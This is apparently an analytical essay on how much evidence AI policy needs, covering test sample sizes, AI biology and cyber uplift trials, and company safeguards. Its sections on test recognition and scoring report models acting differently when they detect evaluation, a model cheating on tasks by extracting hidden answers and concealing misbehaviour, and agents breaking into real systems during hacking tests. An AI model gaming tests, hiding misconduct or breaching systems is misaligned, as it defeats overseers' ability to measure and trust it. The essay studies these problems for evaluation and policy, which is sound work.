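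*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) replies that a high standard of proof leads governments to neglect risks that are hard to study. It gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, whose nine successful flights contributed to engineers' neglect of safety warnings before it exploded on its tenth. Even if each flight had a 10% chance of disaster, nine successes in a row would happen 39% of the time, so the record was weak evidence of safety. The lack of an observed AI catastrophe is similarly weak evidence if the systems that could cause one are new.

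Casper and colleagues also argue that the available evidence is biased, partly because companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft never published a report explaining why its Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023. Policymakers can partly correct for this missing information. Suppose half of all developers run the 80% study on their models and publish only results that find no danger. If a developer has published nothing, the probability that its model is dangerous rises from 10% to 16%. To make this inference, policymakers need to know roughly how many developers ran the study, which companies may not disclose either.

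The paper compares calls for more evidence with the tobacco industry's, which helped delay regulation for years. It also says that five of the 17 people who signed the 2024 statement had company ties that the statement did not list. A later version acknowledged that several had unlisted affiliations, without naming the companies. This history is a good reason to check who benefits from delay, but it doesn't show that a particular request for evidence is mistaken. In the example, an accurate study would be worth 7.5 units no matter who proposed it.

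In their reply, Casper and colleagues usefully distinguish between two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, for instance by forbidding a release. Process regulation governs how developers work, for instance by making them register large models, assess risks or report incidents. Casper and colleagues accept that scientific ignorance can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules, because those rules produce the missing evidence. They list 15 process measures. By their count, the European Union had fully adopted nine in February 2025, while Britain and the United States had each adopted one, a government institute to study AI risks.

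They defend these measures by arguing that some unnecessary paperwork is negligible compared with the long list of large-scale risks from AI. That comparison is too generous, because registering a model doesn't remove those risks. The paperwork should be weighed against how much the information would improve governments' decisions. A report that costs 1 unit and is as accurate as the 80% study is well worth its cost. A report only as accurate as the 50% study is a waste, at least for a developer starting from 10%, unless other evidence makes it useful.

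Another reason to make reporting compulsory is that a company may be better off not knowing about a risk. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns firms against writing down the dangers they find, because lawyers can use the documents in court. Suppose a positive result has a 12.5% chance and would expose a developer to 100 units in legal costs. The study then has an expected legal cost of 12.5 units, which is more than the 7.5 it is worth. Good's theorem doesn't apply, because running the study changes the payoffs. A rational developer would decline the study even if it were free, although the public would benefit from it.

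The two sides agree more than the titles of their papers suggest. The 2024 statement also calls for more transparency about how companies design and develop AI, according to Stanford RegLab's list of its priorities. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which tries to summarise what AI researchers around the world agree on, likewise calls for governments to set up reporting by leading developers to generate evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that China, the European Union and the United States had all begun to introduce such measures.

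They still disagree about costly restrictions on companies. "A high evidentiary standard" is too vague to settle this, because the probability of harm that justifies a rule depends on the size of the loss it would prevent. For a rule that costs 300 units, the threshold is 60% if the loss is 500 units, but only 0.6% if the loss is 50,000. A legislator who demands strong evidence in both cases makes the same mistake as a drug regulator who applies one threshold to every disease.

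The value of a study also depends on whether the decision can be reversed. If the 20-unit safeguard were permanent, a later study could not lead anyone to remove it, and the developer would lose the 7.5 units that the study is worth. A law that expires unless renewed avoids part of this loss. Similarly, a company cannot recall a model's weights after publishing them, so a study that later finds a danger comes too late to help. People who want strong evidence before an irreversible rule should therefore also ask for it before an irreversible release.

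Policymakers can also decide in advance what they will do after each possible result. Such "if-then" commitments let people who disagree about the danger agree on the response. If the planned response is the same for every result, policymakers also learn early that the study is useless. These commitments work badly if nobody is willing to carry out the promised response, as Anthropic found with its promise to pause.

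## When measurements of AI cannot be relied on

An if-then commitment also fails if the measurement behind it is wrong. A test may be too small to catch a rare failure, or the model may behave differently because it detects that it is being tested. The result may depend on the testers' counting method, or it may come from a test of a model that the developer has already replaced. In any of these cases, a reassuring result is a poor reason to drop a worst-case assumption.

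### Failures too rare to see

Suppose a model does something harmful in a fraction r of its uses. The chance that n independent trials show no failures is (1 − r)^n. Testers who see no failures can set an upper limit on r by finding the rate that would make such a clean result only 5% likely. Solving

(1 − r)^n = 0.05

gives r ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It is why a clean result in 100 mice would leave room for an infection rate of 3%. Testers who are content with 90% confidence can use 2.3/n, as *SignalCount* (2026) does when estimating how many records in a large collection match a description.

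If a model completes 300 trials without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 1%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million takes about 3 million trials without a failure, and even that rate may be too high. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies the failure rate by the number of uses to get the expected number of failures. If people use a model 100 million times a day, a rate of one in a million means about 100 failures a day. That might be acceptable if the failures are rude replies, but not if they are working instructions for a weapon.

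The trials also have to be independent and resemble real use. The same paper collected 9,000 answers from each model, but used only 90 prompts. If every answer had been safe, the rule would put the failure rate below about 0.03% for those 90 prompts. But users will send other prompts, and even if the 90 were a random sample of what users send, up to about 3% of all prompts (3/90) could reliably lead to harm.

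Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out when a clean result is good evidence. One example is a test of 520 prompts, the size of the public benchmark AdvBench. If a dangerous model would respond harmfully to 1% of the prompts and an acceptable model to 0.5%, a clean result would lower a 10% probability of danger to 0.8%, and the developer could drop the 20-unit safeguard. If the rates were 0.1% and 0.05%, it would lower the probability only to 7.9%, still above the 4% threshold. Kaur concludes that current benchmarks are large enough for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

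Kaur proposes a test that separates dangerous models from safe ones more sharply. If a test brings out harmful behavior in 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, a single clean run lowers a 10% probability of danger to about 1.2%. Learning as much from ordinary prompts would take roughly 4,400 of them at the lower pair of harm rates. A test that brings out harm in 90% of both kinds of model is useless, despite its high success rate. But Kaur's percentages are only illustrations, and measuring them for a real test would require models already known to be dangerous or safe.

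Testers can also break a rare harm into steps. Suppose an AI agent has to complete three steps to cause a disaster. About 400 clean trials of each step, or 1,200 in all, would put an upper limit of 1% on the chance of completing each one, and so one in a million on the chance of completing all three. Trials of the second and third steps have to start from the point where the previous step succeeded. If testers try every step from a fresh start, they are assuming that the steps are independent, but an agent that can complete the first may be much more likely to complete the others. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) studies how testers should divide their trials among such steps, and warns that a clean record limits the overall risk only if they have a sound model of how much harm failures would cause.

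*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) proposes addressing failures nobody has listed by testing until the chance of meeting a new kind of failure is below a chosen limit. The method controls the risk of stopping too early after a lucky run. But it applies only to inputs like those the testers used, and reaching a very low limit would still take a very long time.

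### Models that recognise a test

If a model behaves differently when it is tested, repeating the test may not help, because a model that recognised it once will probably do so again. Suppose dangerous models recognise the study that normally detects 80% of them half the time, and then behave well. The study now detects only 40% of dangerous models, and a negative result lowers the probability of danger from 10% to 6.6%, so the developer has to keep the 20-unit safeguard. Once dangerous models recognise the study more than about a fifth of the time, a negative result no longer justifies dropping the safeguard.

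Models are fairly good at telling tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models which records of conversations and coding sessions came from tests. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random test record as more test-like than a random record of real use. Guessing would score 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model from each of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI did better than its predecessors.

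Asking a model whether it is being tested measures its ability to recognize a test. The model may never wonder about this unprompted, or may notice a test and carry on as usual. Recognizing a test can also bias results in either direction. Li and colleagues point out that a model may behave well because it thinks someone is checking, or badly because it thinks nothing in a simulation matters.

Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognize a test. In 2025, the evaluation group Apollo Research and OpenAI found that models took fewer covert actions when they reasoned that they were in a test. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, note that some of the apparent benefit of training against such actions may therefore come from models recognizing the test. They also cite Knecht and colleagues (2026), who found that openly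 mentioning a test had little effect on reasoning models' behavior. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites earlier work in which only five of 25 models showed a gap of more than 1% in how often they complied with requests. The effect seems to vary a lot between models, so a developer can't assume that it is absent or that it explains every good result.

A model may recognise a test without mentioning it. In six models whose weights are public, Heidari and colleagues found internal signals that distinguished test prompts from ordinary ones, but at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign of this. They also report a case of the opposite problem, in which an outside evaluator declined to judge whether one leading model was misaligned, because its answers so often stated that it was in a test.

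Better behavior can be a reason for concern. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model in June, it found open cheating, and OpenAI shared incidents in which the model had concealed misbehavior. METR found this somewhat reassuring, because a company that catches clumsy misconduct would probably also catch something worse. If later models misbehave much less, METR might become more worried, because the models may have learned to avoid detection. This caution is reasonable, but if good and bad behavior both count as warnings, testers can't use the test to determine whether a model is safe and need some other kind of evidence.

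Good behavior in tests is a weak reason to remove a safeguard until a developer also has evidence that doesn't depend on the model being unaware of the test. The best source of such evidence is real use with safeguards still in place. METR credited OpenAI's extensive monitoring of models inside the company with revealing relevant incidents. Developers can also measure how recognizable each test is and replace the most obvious ones.

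### Results that depend on the scoring

METR's main measure of a model's ability is its 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how METR treated attempts in which the model cheated, for instance by extracting hidden information about the expected answer.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
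|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | – |

METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. The lowest put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, and the highest was nearly seven weeks of full-time work. Excluding the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, so the upper end of the interval for the resulting estimate is more than five years of full-time work.

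How to count cheating depends on the purpose of the measurement. A company that wants to know whether the model can build a large program should count cheating as failure, because a stolen answer doesn't show that the model can build one. If the worry is that the model will break rules to get a result, the cheating rate is the relevant measurement. METR believes that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect that rate.

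METR still used other test results that OpenAI shared, along with the long-term trend in AI progress, to judge that the model was not far beyond the best existing ones and could not fully automate AI research. This is a sensible best estimate from indirect evidence, but a trend does not reliably predict a sudden jump. OpenAI also had the right to review the post before publication, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

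Other measurements are just as sensitive to scoring. Heidari and colleagues had a second AI model score the same answers from the Olmo models for signs of evaluation awareness on two scales. On a four-point scale, with instructions to choose the lower category when unsure, it found some sign in roughly 3–6% of the answers from fully trained versions. On a scale from 0 to 100, it found some sign in about 57–67% of them.

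A low score may also mean that the testers didn't try hard enough. Li and colleagues found that questions chosen to work well on one model could work badly on another, lowering its measured ability to recognise tests by up to 0.08 on their scale. A developer who used the same questions for every model could therefore wrongly conclude that one was less aware of tests. Testers need to adapt their questions to each model and treat the best score they obtain as a minimum estimate of its ability. A high score can also mislead, as when a model does well on a biology benchmark that turns out to be a poor measure of laboratory skill.

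Testers can guard against disputes over scoring by choosing the rules before they see any results, then reporting the results under each reasonable alternative. If a company had promised extra safeguards for models with a time horizon above 10 hours, all three of METR's estimates would have triggered them, however cheating was counted. With a limit of 40 hours, whether the safeguards applied would have depended on how cheating was counted. The company should have treated the model's ability as unknown and kept whatever precautions it applies to such models.

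### Results that expire

A sound result can be out of date by the time it is published. Li and colleagues published their study in September 2026, but the newest OpenAI model it covered was GPT-5.4, and METR had already evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June. The study found that newer models recognise tests better, which suggests that GPT-5.4's scores understate what its successors can do.

Rules can go out of date in the same way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of rules that apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Developers can now also improve a model by letting it use more computing power to answer, so a model below the limit may gain abilities that the rule's designers expected only above it.

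Developers can allow for this by adding a margin for expected progress. The length of programming task that AI agents can reliably complete roughly tripled in the year before that report. Suppose a study takes three months and the decision based on it has to hold for another six. At the same pace, task length would grow by a factor of about 2.3 in those nine months. A developer who wants a safeguard in place before its models can handle 10-hour tasks should install it when the study shows a task length of about 4.4 hours.

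A safety margin for future progress depends on a forecast, and progress may come suddenly. It helps to give each test result an expiry date, and to withdraw the result early if the developer changes the model substantially. The worst-case assumption then applies again unless somebody repeats the test. Quick tests that a developer can run on every version are often more useful for keeping results current than a single thorough study, even if each test is less accurate.

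### Tests that cause harm

A test can itself do harm. In 2026, AI models broke into real systems during tests of their hacking ability. In July, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Anthropic also disclosed that its models had breached real organisations during tests it had configured incorrectly.

In both companies, the testers had relied on the test environment to keep the models away from real systems. A worst-case assumption would have covered this risk with little effort. Testers would treat every test environment as open to the outside world until someone independent had checked it, and would assume during the test that the check had missed something. The first part requires an inspection before each run, and the second requires watching for outside connections and being ready to stop. These precautions are worthwhile even without an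 estimate of the chance of a leak, because the effort is small compared with the harm of an attack on a real company.

The risk also affects whether a test is worth running. The 80% study was worth 7.5 units to a developer who started from a 10% probability of danger. If running it carries a 2% chance of causing a 500-unit loss, the expected harm is 10 units, so the developer should not run it. If an inspection costing 1 unit reduces that chance to 0.2%, the expected harm falls to 1 unit and the study has a net value of 5.5 units.

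### Probabilities without direct data

No test can measure the chance that AI will cause human extinction, so people who want a figure have to ask forecasters. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not base policy on their estimates.

They consider three ways to justify a probability of extinction from AI. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, but no past events are similar enough to extinction from AI. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids by combining records of small impacts with physics, but there is no comparable theory of how AI and its governance will develop. That leaves personal judgment, and people's judgments differ widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, after participants had spent months trying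 to persuade one another, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and the median "superforecaster", someone with a strong record of predicting other events, gave 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures close to zero.

A forecaster's good record on other questions doesn't show that their estimate of AI risk is right. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. The second would put a one-in-a-million risk at 1%, which is ten thousand times too high. Yet telling the two apart reliably would take about a hundred million forecasts under one standard scoring rule and about a trillion under another. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that forecasters' estimates of AI risk are too high, partly because people who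 already worry about AI may be more inclined to take up forecasting.

They accept that forecasts may help companies and other private decision makers, but think that a state that restricts people's freedom owes those people a justification they could reasonably accept, and that a guess does not provide one. They want governments to reject restrictions on AI development and choose policies that suit a range of risk estimates and would do some good even if the risk were negligible.

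The usual reply is that a decision can imply a probability even when nobody states one. If a government compares expected losses and rejects a 300-unit restriction that would prevent a 500-unit loss, it is acting as though the probability of that loss is below 60%. If it rejects a 20-unit safeguard against the same loss, the implied probability is below 4%. Critics can at least dispute a probability that is stated explicitly.

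Narayanan and Kapoor answer that a court can acquit a defendant for lack of proof without finding guilt improbable, and a government could similarly decline to restrict people because nobody has met the burden of proof. That explains why the government has no right to act on a guess, but its reason for not acting doesn't change the expected loss. If the loss is extinction, nobody can correct the decision afterwards.

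Narayanan and Kapoor's own rule for choosing policies is also less neutral than it sounds. The 20-unit safeguard does no good if the risk is zero, so a government that requires every policy to be worthwhile at negligible risk would reject it even if the true probability were 30%. This is a best-case assumption, the reverse of the worst-case assumption they want governments to avoid. A reader commenting on the essay asks why policies shouldn't also have to do well if the risk is high. The same reader points out that uncertainty also applies to the essay's confident prediction that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction.

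The objection to precise figures is still strong for expensive policies. Suppose officials trust the tournament only enough to think that the truth lies somewhere near the two medians, 0.38% and 3%. A precaution with a threshold probability of 0.1% is then justified on either figure, and one with a threshold of 20% is justified on neither. A precaution with a threshold of 1% is justified on the higher median but not the lower, and averaging the two would hide this disagreement without resolving it.

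### Scenarios for insurers

Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, agree that past events are a poor guide to disasters from AI. They add that nobody has thought of many of the possible disasters, so nobody can assign them probabilities. They propose having people write detailed scenarios and then asking insurance experts to put numbers on them.

The idea comes from an American programme for terrorism insurance. The programme asked insurers to estimate their losses if a car bomb containing radioactive material exploded at a particular street corner in Atlanta, on a given date and with a given wind. Nothing like this had happened in any city, but the details were enough for insurers to work out which customers would make claims.

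For AI, an agency would write a similarly specific story. Underwriters, the people who set terms for insurance, would estimate how likely it was over a given period and how much damage it would do. They would also revise their estimates as real events occurred. The agency would combine the answers into an overall estimate of the risk, publish it and begin again with a new story. In the simplest version of the model, the expected loss per year from one kind of disaster is

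expected number of events per year × average loss per event.

A disaster with a rate of 0.01 per year and an average loss of 2,000 units adds 20 units a year to the total. An analyst who relied only on the historical record would have counted it as zero.

Carpenter and colleagues want the people who write the stories to be independent of the people who put numbers on them. They expect detail to correct both excessive fear and complacency, because an underwriter can look for the step in a story that wouldn't work. But detail could also make these errors worse, since people often find a specific story more convincing even though every added detail makes it less likely. The estimates are also difficult to add up, because one street corner in Atlanta has to represent thousands of other places, and if two stories overlap, the agency will count some of the same losses twice.

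The proposal doesn't fully answer Narayanan and Kapoor. Underwriters have no records of AI catastrophes either, and the Atlanta exercise mainly asked them to estimate losses, which they could work out from their own policies. The exercise is therefore better evidence that experts can estimate the damage from an imagined disaster than that they can estimate its probability.

An estimate of the damage is useful even without a probability, because it helps determine how likely a scenario must be for a safeguard to be worth its cost. If underwriters put the loss from a scenario at 5,000 units, a safeguard that costs 20 units and would prevent the loss is worth buying at any probability above 0.4%. Officials then have to judge only whether the scenario is more likely than that.

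## Biological and cyber precautions, and what later evidence showed

AI companies have made similar judgments about their own models, adding safeguards without having shown that the danger was present. In May 2025, Anthropic put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help novices make weapons. In February 2026, OpenAI did the same for GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that might have been able to automate serious cyberattacks. Later evidence left the biological danger in doubt, while OpenAI soon found much stronger hacking abilities in a newer model.

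### What Anthropic could not rule out

Under Anthropic's policy at the time, a model crossed the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it could significantly help people with a basic scientific or technical education obtain, produce or deploy them. Anthropic had to apply stricter safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3, to any model that crossed the threshold or that it had not yet shown to be far enough below it.

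Anthropic had judged its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, to be far enough below the threshold. According to the company's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Claude Opus 4 did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on tests that stand in for weapons work, including tasks about acquiring viruses. Some outside testers also reported that its performance was qualitatively different from that of any model they had tried. Claude Sonnet 4 also improved, but its results did not come near the threshold, so Anthropic was not treating every new model as dangerous.

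None of this showed whether a person could turn the model's help into a weapon. Experts had told Anthropic that making one takes a long time, requires skill as well as knowledge, and often fails. Written tests mainly measure knowledge. Anthropic was still evaluating Claude Opus 4 when it released the model, and said such evaluations take longer as models approach a threshold.

Classifiers blocked a narrow range of content, at first only content about biological weapons. Anthropic meant them to stop extended help with a long project, not to block single facts that anyone can look up, such as the chemical formula for sarin. Anthropic also monitored conversations afterwards, paid outsiders who reported ways around the classifiers, and exempted some customers after checking who they were. A separate set of more than 100 security controls protected the model's weights from criminals and other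 non-state attackers.

Anthropic said it might remove or adjust the safeguards if it concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold. Its announcement set no deadline and did not specify which test result would be enough to support that conclusion. Anthropic also wanted to practise running the safeguards before it needed them, which was a reason to introduce them even if Claude Opus 4 turned out to be harmless.

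### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

That summer, the research nonprofit Active Site tested whether AI helps novices do laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The study had 153 participants, each with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, and ran for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Earlier hands-on studies had been short or had involved ten people at most.

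The researchers randomly assigned participants to two groups. The 76 people in one group could use the internet but not AI. The 77 in the other could also use AI, including Claude Opus 4 and leading models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Everyone received four hours of training in using AI before being assigned to a group.

Participants worked alone on five tasks. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus that cannot reproduce by itself. The laboratory supplied the equipment and materials, but participants had to find their own methods and choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The scientists who judged the results did not know which group had produced them.

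Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports that four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three core tasks. It also gives the success rate for each task.

| Task | Internet and AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
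| Producing the virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The AI and internet groups did not differ to a statistically significant degree in completing the core tasks. The strongest sign of a benefit from AI was in growing cells, where the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% of the AI group succeeded at that task, significantly more than the 63% of the internet group. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group reached the step.

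Because so few people finished, the researchers combined all five tasks in an analysis designed after the trial. They estimated that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That interval includes a moderate reduction in the chance of success, no effect, and more than a doubling. Under their model, the probability that AI helped at all was 85.5%. An analysis designed after a trial is weaker evidence than a planned one, but several versions of this one gave similar results.

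The participants' records suggest some reasons for the small effect. AI models often gave wrong DNA sequences and materials, and novices may not have known enough to notice. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded a picture, although a model might have been able to tell from one what was wrong with their cells. But people who used AI more did not do better at growing cells, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

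### Effects the trial could have missed

The researchers had planned for much higher success rates of 18.8% with the internet and 40.4% with AI. With about 75 people in each group, the trial would have had a 90% chance of detecting a difference that large. The actual rates were so low that one or two people could change the result.

Hong and colleagues used the internet group's actual success rate of 6.6% to calculate the trial's chance of detecting an effect. It had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks, which would have raised the success rate to about 12.3%. It had about a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds.

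Suppose someone had thought before the trial that AI was equally likely to double the odds or to have no effect. A non-significant result would occur 64% of the time if AI doubled the odds and about 95% of the time if it had no effect, so the trial's non-significant result would lower their probability of a doubling from 50% to about 40%. If they had instead thought a tripling and no effect equally likely, their probability of a tripling would fall to about 22%. The AI group did slightly worse, which is somewhat stronger evidence against a large benefit than a non-significant result alone. The trial therefore made a very large effect unlikely but was much weaker evidence against a moderate one.

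A trial with a 90% chance of detecting a doubling would have needed about 440 people in each group, nearly six times as many as the actual trial had. The actual trial could also have used easier tasks or given people more time, as long as success was still informative about the danger.

### Large gains on a computer

AI helped novices much more with tasks done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested people with little biology experience on eight sets of difficult questions and computer tasks, some of which took up to 13 hours. Participants with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts had also attempted four of the sets without AI, and the novices with AI beat them on three.

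The study had 57 participants, fewer than the laboratory trial. Ten had backgrounds such as English or philosophy and alternated between working with and without AI. The other 47, who had technical training and could program, usually did one task each. A few participants found some of the questions online. These weaknesses make the exact figure uncertain, but they probably do not explain a gain of that size.

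Both studies used models from roughly the same period, so newer AI does not explain the difference. The most likely explanation is that laboratory work takes more than knowing the right answer. Someone can read a correct description of how to keep cells alive and still contaminate them. The two figures also measure different things, since one compares the accuracy of answers and the other compares rates of practical success.

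Zhang and colleagues also found that AI models working alone often did better than novices using them. People may therefore get more from the same models as they learn to use them, and the danger could grow even if nobody released a better model. This makes poor performance in the laboratory less reassuring.

### What forecasters expected

Before the laboratory results were available, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict them. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. Most forecasters overestimated both how well the novices would do and how much AI would help them.

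The superforecasters came closest, with medians of 8% and 16%, while the virologists' medians were 30% and 40%. The groups were small, so the differences between them are uncertain, but expertise in virology did not appear to help people predict how well novices would do.

The forecasters also estimated the chance that people would accidentally or deliberately cause a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. After the results came out, 65 forecasters answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

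That change is modest for a result that surprised so many people, but it is reasonable because the trial measured one route to one kind of harm, and an estimate for 2028 has to allow for models that did not exist in 2025. The forecasters' estimates also moved closer together.

### Why the trial did not settle the question

To justify removing the safeguards from Claude Opus 4, the trial would have had to show that the model did not significantly help people with a basic technical education. The trial was well designed for this in some ways. Participants could use Claude Opus 4 itself, and most were science or engineering undergraduates, the kind of people Anthropic's threshold describes. But the interval reaches 2.62, so the result does not rule out substantial help. Participants also worked alone, while the threshold covers groups too.

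The trial did not show that the safeguards were necessary either. The interval includes the possibility of no effect, and the planned comparison slightly favoured the internet group. A participant who completed every task would still have been far from making a weapon, because the trial did not require them to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the steps into one project. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst risk from leading AI models.

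The biological risk was still in Karnofsky's grey zone in February 2026, more than nine months after Anthropic introduced the safeguards. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he wrote of the risk that "we still lack compelling evidence that it is high either". He also mentioned a randomised trial with forthcoming results. He may have meant a different trial from the one by Hong and colleagues, whose paper is dated six days before his post, but his remark about the evidence fits their results in any case.

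By then the question about Claude Opus 4 also mattered much less in practice, because Anthropic had released stronger models, and finding the old one harmless would not have shown that the newer ones were safe. Anthropic kept the Level 3 protections when it rewrote its policy that month, as thezvi notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

Later evidence suggests that trained people may benefit more from AI than novices do. In a written planning exercise that Anthropic reported in 2026, biologists with PhDs scored 0.64 with AI and 0.37 with only the internet. Even the best plans were not fully workable, and because the exercise was only written, the scores may overstate what the biologists could have done in a laboratory. Experts are much rarer than novices. If one person in a million wanted to kill on a large scale, a country of 300 million would have about 300 such people, while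 a profession of 200,000 would probably have none. But experts need less help to succeed and will probably get useful help from AI first, so a company that studies only novices may recognize the danger late.

### Lessons from running the trial

One of the trial's organisers, writing for METR, notes that AI companies often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, while the trial took eight weeks and its preparation took much longer. Four leading models came out during the trial. The organiser proposes running a large trial about every six months and using the results to check the quick tests that companies can run on every model.

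Under this proposal, new models would be in use for months before a trial covered them. The organiser considers that delay acceptable if the company can still tighten a model's safeguards after release and misuse in the meantime is unlikely. The proposal would not work for models whose weights anyone can download.

The trial cost $1.9 million, less than the estimated $2.9 million for one leading set of biology questions. Staff were harder to find than money, because the trial needed four people for more than a year. The price is small compared with the cost of keeping an unnecessary safeguard on a widely used model, so more trials are probably worth running if their results could change what companies do.

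The organiser also advises companies to develop safeguards before a trial shows they are needed. Classifiers take months to build, so a company that waits for proof will not have one ready when the proof arrives. Early use also lets developers find and correct mistaken refusals. This argument supports building safeguards even when the probability of danger is fairly low, but it is a weaker reason to keep them all switched on. A company could build a classifier, test it on part of its traffic and then decide how strictly to apply it.

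### Whether the biological safeguards were too strong

Given what Anthropic knew in May 2025, the classifiers were a reasonable precaution. Anthropic had not established that they were necessary, but people working from best estimates might have chosen them too. A few months later, the median forecaster still expected AI to more than double the share of novices who completed the core tasks. The forecast was wrong, but it shows that informed people considered the danger plausible.

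The forecasters' answers can also be used to estimate roughly when safeguards are worth their cost. Parry and colleagues asked them to imagine a later trial in which 25% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 5% of the internet group. The median estimate of the annual chance of a very large outbreak then rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. If such an outbreak does $1 trillion in damage, the increase adds an expected loss of $4 billion a year. If the safeguards cost $50 million a year and would prevent half of that loss, they are worth their cost when the chance that AI helps this much is above 2.5%.

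The weak point in this calculation is the assumption that the safeguards prevent half of the loss. Someone blocked by Anthropic's classifiers may turn to another company's model. If the safeguards prevent only a twentieth of the loss, the threshold rises to 25%, and it is much less clear that Anthropic should have installed them. The case for installing them therefore depends on what other companies do as well as on Claude Opus 4's capabilities.

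The security controls are harder to judge because, as Karnofsky fears, they may have drawn effort away from other protections. But they also protected Anthropic's models against theft for purposes unrelated to biology, so their value did not depend entirely on the biological risk that the company could not rule out.

The trial weakened the case for the classifiers but did not eliminate it. Someone who now thinks a large benefit to novices is half as likely as before should be willing to give up half as much to protect against it. Anthropic could respond by making the classifiers cheaper to run and more precise, which it had already begun to do.

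### Why OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as "High"

OpenAI classifies dangerous abilities under its Preparedness Framework. It rates a model "High" in cybersecurity if the model removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking. A model could do this by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the search for serious software flaws and ways to exploit them.

OpenAI had expected a model to reach this level. Its models' scores on a set of hacking puzzles had risen from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*. OpenAI judged the November model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, below "High" but predicted that a model would cross the threshold soon. TechInformed reported that OpenAI had begun to plan as if each new model might cross it.

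OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes three cybersecurity tests with pass marks, and GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three. It did about as well as its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, on professional hacking puzzles, and slightly better at exploiting flaws in web applications (90% against 87%). It improved much more in simulated attacks on computer networks, completing 12 of 15 scenarios, compared with eight for GPT-5.2-Codex.

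These results were good evidence of progress but did not show that the model was "High". A scenario counted as completed if the model succeeded in at least one of 16 attempts, so the score is a poor measure of how reliably it could carry out an attack. The simulated networks also had no defenders to notice an intruder and respond. OpenAI considered success on all three tests necessary but not sufficient for a "High" rating.

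An outside company, Irregular, found a less consistent improvement. GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in 86% of Irregular's network attack challenges, 72% of those on finding and exploiting software flaws, and 53% of those on avoiding detection. The older GPT-5.2 Thinking, which OpenAI had not treated as "High", scored 100%, 80% and 53%. Irregular ran the two models with different software, so the comparison is rough. GPT-5.3-Codex also failed every challenge in a separate test of longer, multi-stage attacks.

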